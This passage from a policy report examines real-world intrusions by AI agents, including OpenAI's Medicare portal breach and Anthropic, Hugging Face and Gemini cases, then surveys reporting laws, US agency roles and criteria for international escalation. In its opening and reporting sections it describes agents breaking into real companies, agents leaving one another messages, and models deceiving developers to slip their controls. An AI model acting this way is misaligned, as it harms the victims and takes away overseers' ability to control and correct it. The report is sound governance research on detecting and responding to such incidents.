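According to Anthropic, all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. If so, their intrusions were closer to malfunctions, whereas many of the Hugging Face agents realised they were attacking a real company. The two kinds of intrusion could leave identical traces on a victim's machines. Even a victim with perfect logs would need the developer's help to tell them apart, and the developer would obviously prefer one answer.

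Google's case has the least documentation. A short Ukrainian news item about the OpenAI breach in Australia mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The item calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April date.

| Case | Break-in | Developer found out | Victim told | What the victim believed before that |
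|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare portal (OpenAI)** | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Apparently unaware |
| **Three organisations (Anthropic)** | From April 2026 | By 24 July | 27 July | Two unaware; no public record for the third |
| **Three companies (Google)** | May 2026 | No public record | No public record | No public record |

The developer does not always hold all the evidence. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular. In such cases the evaluator wrote the instructions and may hold the logs. Customers who build a model into their own products may also have evidence the developer lacks. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes developers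 who understand how a model behaves but never see its effects, and customers who see the effects but don't understand the model. Their contracts typically keep each from seeing the other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other.

### Who is in charge in the United States

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response to cyber incidents into separate jobs. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect their systems, fix weaknesses and find out who else is at risk. The Justice Department, through the FBI, collects evidence, attributes the attack and looks for ways to disrupt the attacker. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence to both. The agencies work at the same time, and for a significant incident they set up a joint coordination group.

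This division of roles still appears to hold. A presidential directive normally stays in force until a president replaces it, and CISA's December 2024 draft of a new national response plan uses the same roles. The intelligence role looks the least secure, because the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts in August 2025 that affected the centre responsible for it.

An incident caused by an AI agent with no human attacker fits easily within the first job, helping the victim. The directive defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers and the information on them, so CISA could help without knowing whether an attacker existed.

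The FBI's job fits less well. It can seize servers and obtain a developer's records through the courts, which would be very useful against a runaway agent. But the agency with the strongest powers to collect evidence would then be one whose job is to find a culprit, as it was after TWA Flight 800. The directive has no equivalent of the rule on which agency leads an air crash investigation. There is less need for one, because neither CISA nor the FBI has to wait for the other, but the directive doesn't settle what happens if they disagree about whether there was an attacker.

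The 2016 directive gives nobody the job of working out what an AI system was trying to do. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consult it when they respond to incidents. This would help only if they do so early. In the Medicare case, Australia's equivalent heard about the incident after nine days.

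Australia's police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government's review proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. This would give investigators a person or company to pursue even when there is no human attacker.

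### What the reporting rules require

Several governments now require, or will soon require, developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for the developer | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovering a "critical safety incident" |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Determining, or having good reason to believe, that a safety incident happened |
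| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Finding a link, or a reasonably likely one, between the system and the harm |
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose models** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the model was involved |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the code, which developers sign voluntarily, matters more for now.

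None of these rules requires a developer to classify the cause before reporting. A California report needs little more than the date, a short plain description and the reason the incident qualifies. The EU rules require a link between the AI system and the harm, which is much easier to establish than whether a person intended the harm or the system acted knowingly.

The bigger obstacle is that the Californian and EU rules mostly require a report only after somebody has suffered harm, according to a comparison in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). California's rule on stolen model weights, for example, applies only if death, injury or damage follows, but a developer that detects the theft will usually not see what somebody does with the weights afterwards. California's threshold for its most serious category of risk is more than 50 deaths or serious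 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither the Medicare breach nor the attack on Hugging Face came close to that.

Gomez and colleagues found one reporting trigger that applies before any harm occurs. In California, a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls. This is also the one trigger that requires staff to do something close to classifying the cause. On-call staff at OpenAI who saw agents leaving one another messages in June could have interpreted it as deception or as a quirk of the test. Staff who think it was a malfunction have no duty to report it, so the rule is weakest when the first interpretation is likely to be wrong.

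A duty to report that begins with discovery also does little about incidents that nobody looks for. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old records, and that review now costs it more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic searched for incidents after a competitor was embarrassed. Unless the law also requires a search, a developer can delay its duty to report by not checking.

Australia did not require developers to report breaches when OpenAI was deciding what to do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that notification was at their discretion. On 10 November the government said it would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator, in legislation planned for 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It has not said how long developers would have to report. HeadTopics reports that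 those who report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible if the aim is to get a warning before the developer has settled on an explanation with its lawyers.

Under some definitions, the cause of an incident could still determine whether it must be reported. The Future Society's experts found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. If a definition covered only accidents and technical faults, a developer that blamed a criminal customer would have nothing to report. A definition that also covers misuse gives no one a reason to prefer one cause.

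### When misuse becomes a national crisis

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that the government had backed with public money, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players knew that this was misuse, so they did not have to work out the cause.

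The players still struggled to decide whether the steady rise in cyberattacks was a crisis, because there was no obvious point at which a routine problem for the police became an emergency for the cabinet. Without triggers agreed beforehand, they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. Classifying an incident therefore does not by itself settle what to do about it.

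The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they also relied on the developer, which had a reason to play those risks down. The government had a similar reason, because acting against a company it had funded meant admitting a mistake. Players saw public funding and government contracts as a way to demand more information in future, but a government has to write that requirement into the agreements before a crisis.

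In the second turn a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government then had no company to press for help. Nobody would hold a central record of prompts and accounts, because people would be running the model on their own machines. Much of the evidence that separates misuse from the other causes would exist only on the attackers' computers.

These findings come from discussions, and RAND's researchers did not test whether players with agreed thresholds would have decided faster or better. A threshold can also be wrong. If a rule declares a crisis after a certain number of attacks, an attacker would learn how many it can get away with, although that seems a smaller problem than having no rule. A participant in a separate simulation of AI-driven crises made a similar complaint afterwards, saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of them,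 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*.

### Triggers for telling other countries

The national question becomes international as soon as an agent crosses a border, as it did in the Medicare case. Many governments also depend on foreign companies for the evidence. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that the EU should monitor autonomous agents in real time and depend less on American models.

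Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria for deciding when one country's incident needs other countries' attention. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (they should share information) or discard.

The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, stated with a level of confidence. The second is whether the incident falls outside the rules, as military uses may. The third is a short list of events that call for immediate escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, model weights getting out, and loss of the developer's control. The remaining criteria are whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries' help, whether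 it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share.

This order suits the early hours of a crisis because most of the criteria concern what has happened and very few concern why. A government can see that an agent is running outside its developer's control without knowing whether the agent is malfunctioning or hostile. The idea comes partly from public health. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to report any case of smallpox and to share information about unusual outbreaks "irrespective of origin or source". A health ministry therefore doesn't have to decide whether an outbreak is an attack before it warns neighbouring countries.

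Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten past incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They classified Anthropic's report of Chinese-linked hackers using Claude as an immediate escalation. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was classified as an alert, even though nobody had identified its operator or its model. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear.

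The researchers who designed the criteria also judged the ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They did this work in April 2026, before the intrusions that would test the criteria hardest. The Hugging Face intrusion would surely count as loss of the developer's control. The Medicare intrusion is less clear, since OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time if it had been watching. It would probably qualify as an alert on the other criteria, which is more than Australia received for 12 weeks.

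The criteria leave open who applies them. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of incident the developer is almost the only one to see the early signs and has the least incentive to report them. An international trigger therefore depends on national reporting rules, most of which apply only once harm has occurred.

### Warning a government that may be responsible

If the evidence seems to lead abroad, one proposal is to contact the other government through a previously agreed technical channel before anyone publicly names a country. The two sides could exchange limited evidence and explain their intentions, and each could judge whether the other was being honest. Private contact would come first because a public accusation makes it hard for the accused government to hand over logs, even if it is innocent. The players in Smith and colleagues' study wanted such a back channel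 to China.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a series of talks. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government appears to have said publicly that it has used the channel for a real incident.

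A government has good reasons not to ask another government for help early. Asking for help with an agent in its power grid reveals that an agent can get into the grid. If the other government launched the attack, it also learns which of its methods the defenders can detect, and can then change them or delete its records.

The other government's reply may also be worthless, because a government that sent the agents can claim they acted on their own. A warning based on a wrong first reading can also alarm a rival for no reason. The mistaken report about the Illinois pump, for example, would have been harder to withdraw if it had gone to Moscow instead of a federal mailing list.

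The strength of these objections depends on what the message contains. A government can say that autonomous agents are attacking a certain kind of machine, list the addresses they are using and ask whether the other side sees the same thing. It can leave out which of its own systems were open to attack and how it found the intruder. If the other government is the attacker, it already knows the addresses and mainly learns that somebody has noticed. If it turns out that nobody controls the agents, the type of machine and the addresses may be enough for the other country to start securing its networks.

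Silence is safest when the harm is small or has stopped, because waiting then loses little and the investigation may soon show whether the rival was involved. If agents are still spreading, silence does the most damage when the rival is innocent. The European players in RAND's exercise found negotiations too slow to help once their crisis had begun, so two governments that want to exchange such messages should agree on their form before a crisis. They should also agree on who will respond, since a working contact address doesn't guarantee a quick response. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat for almost 36 hours at the agency's address for security warnings.
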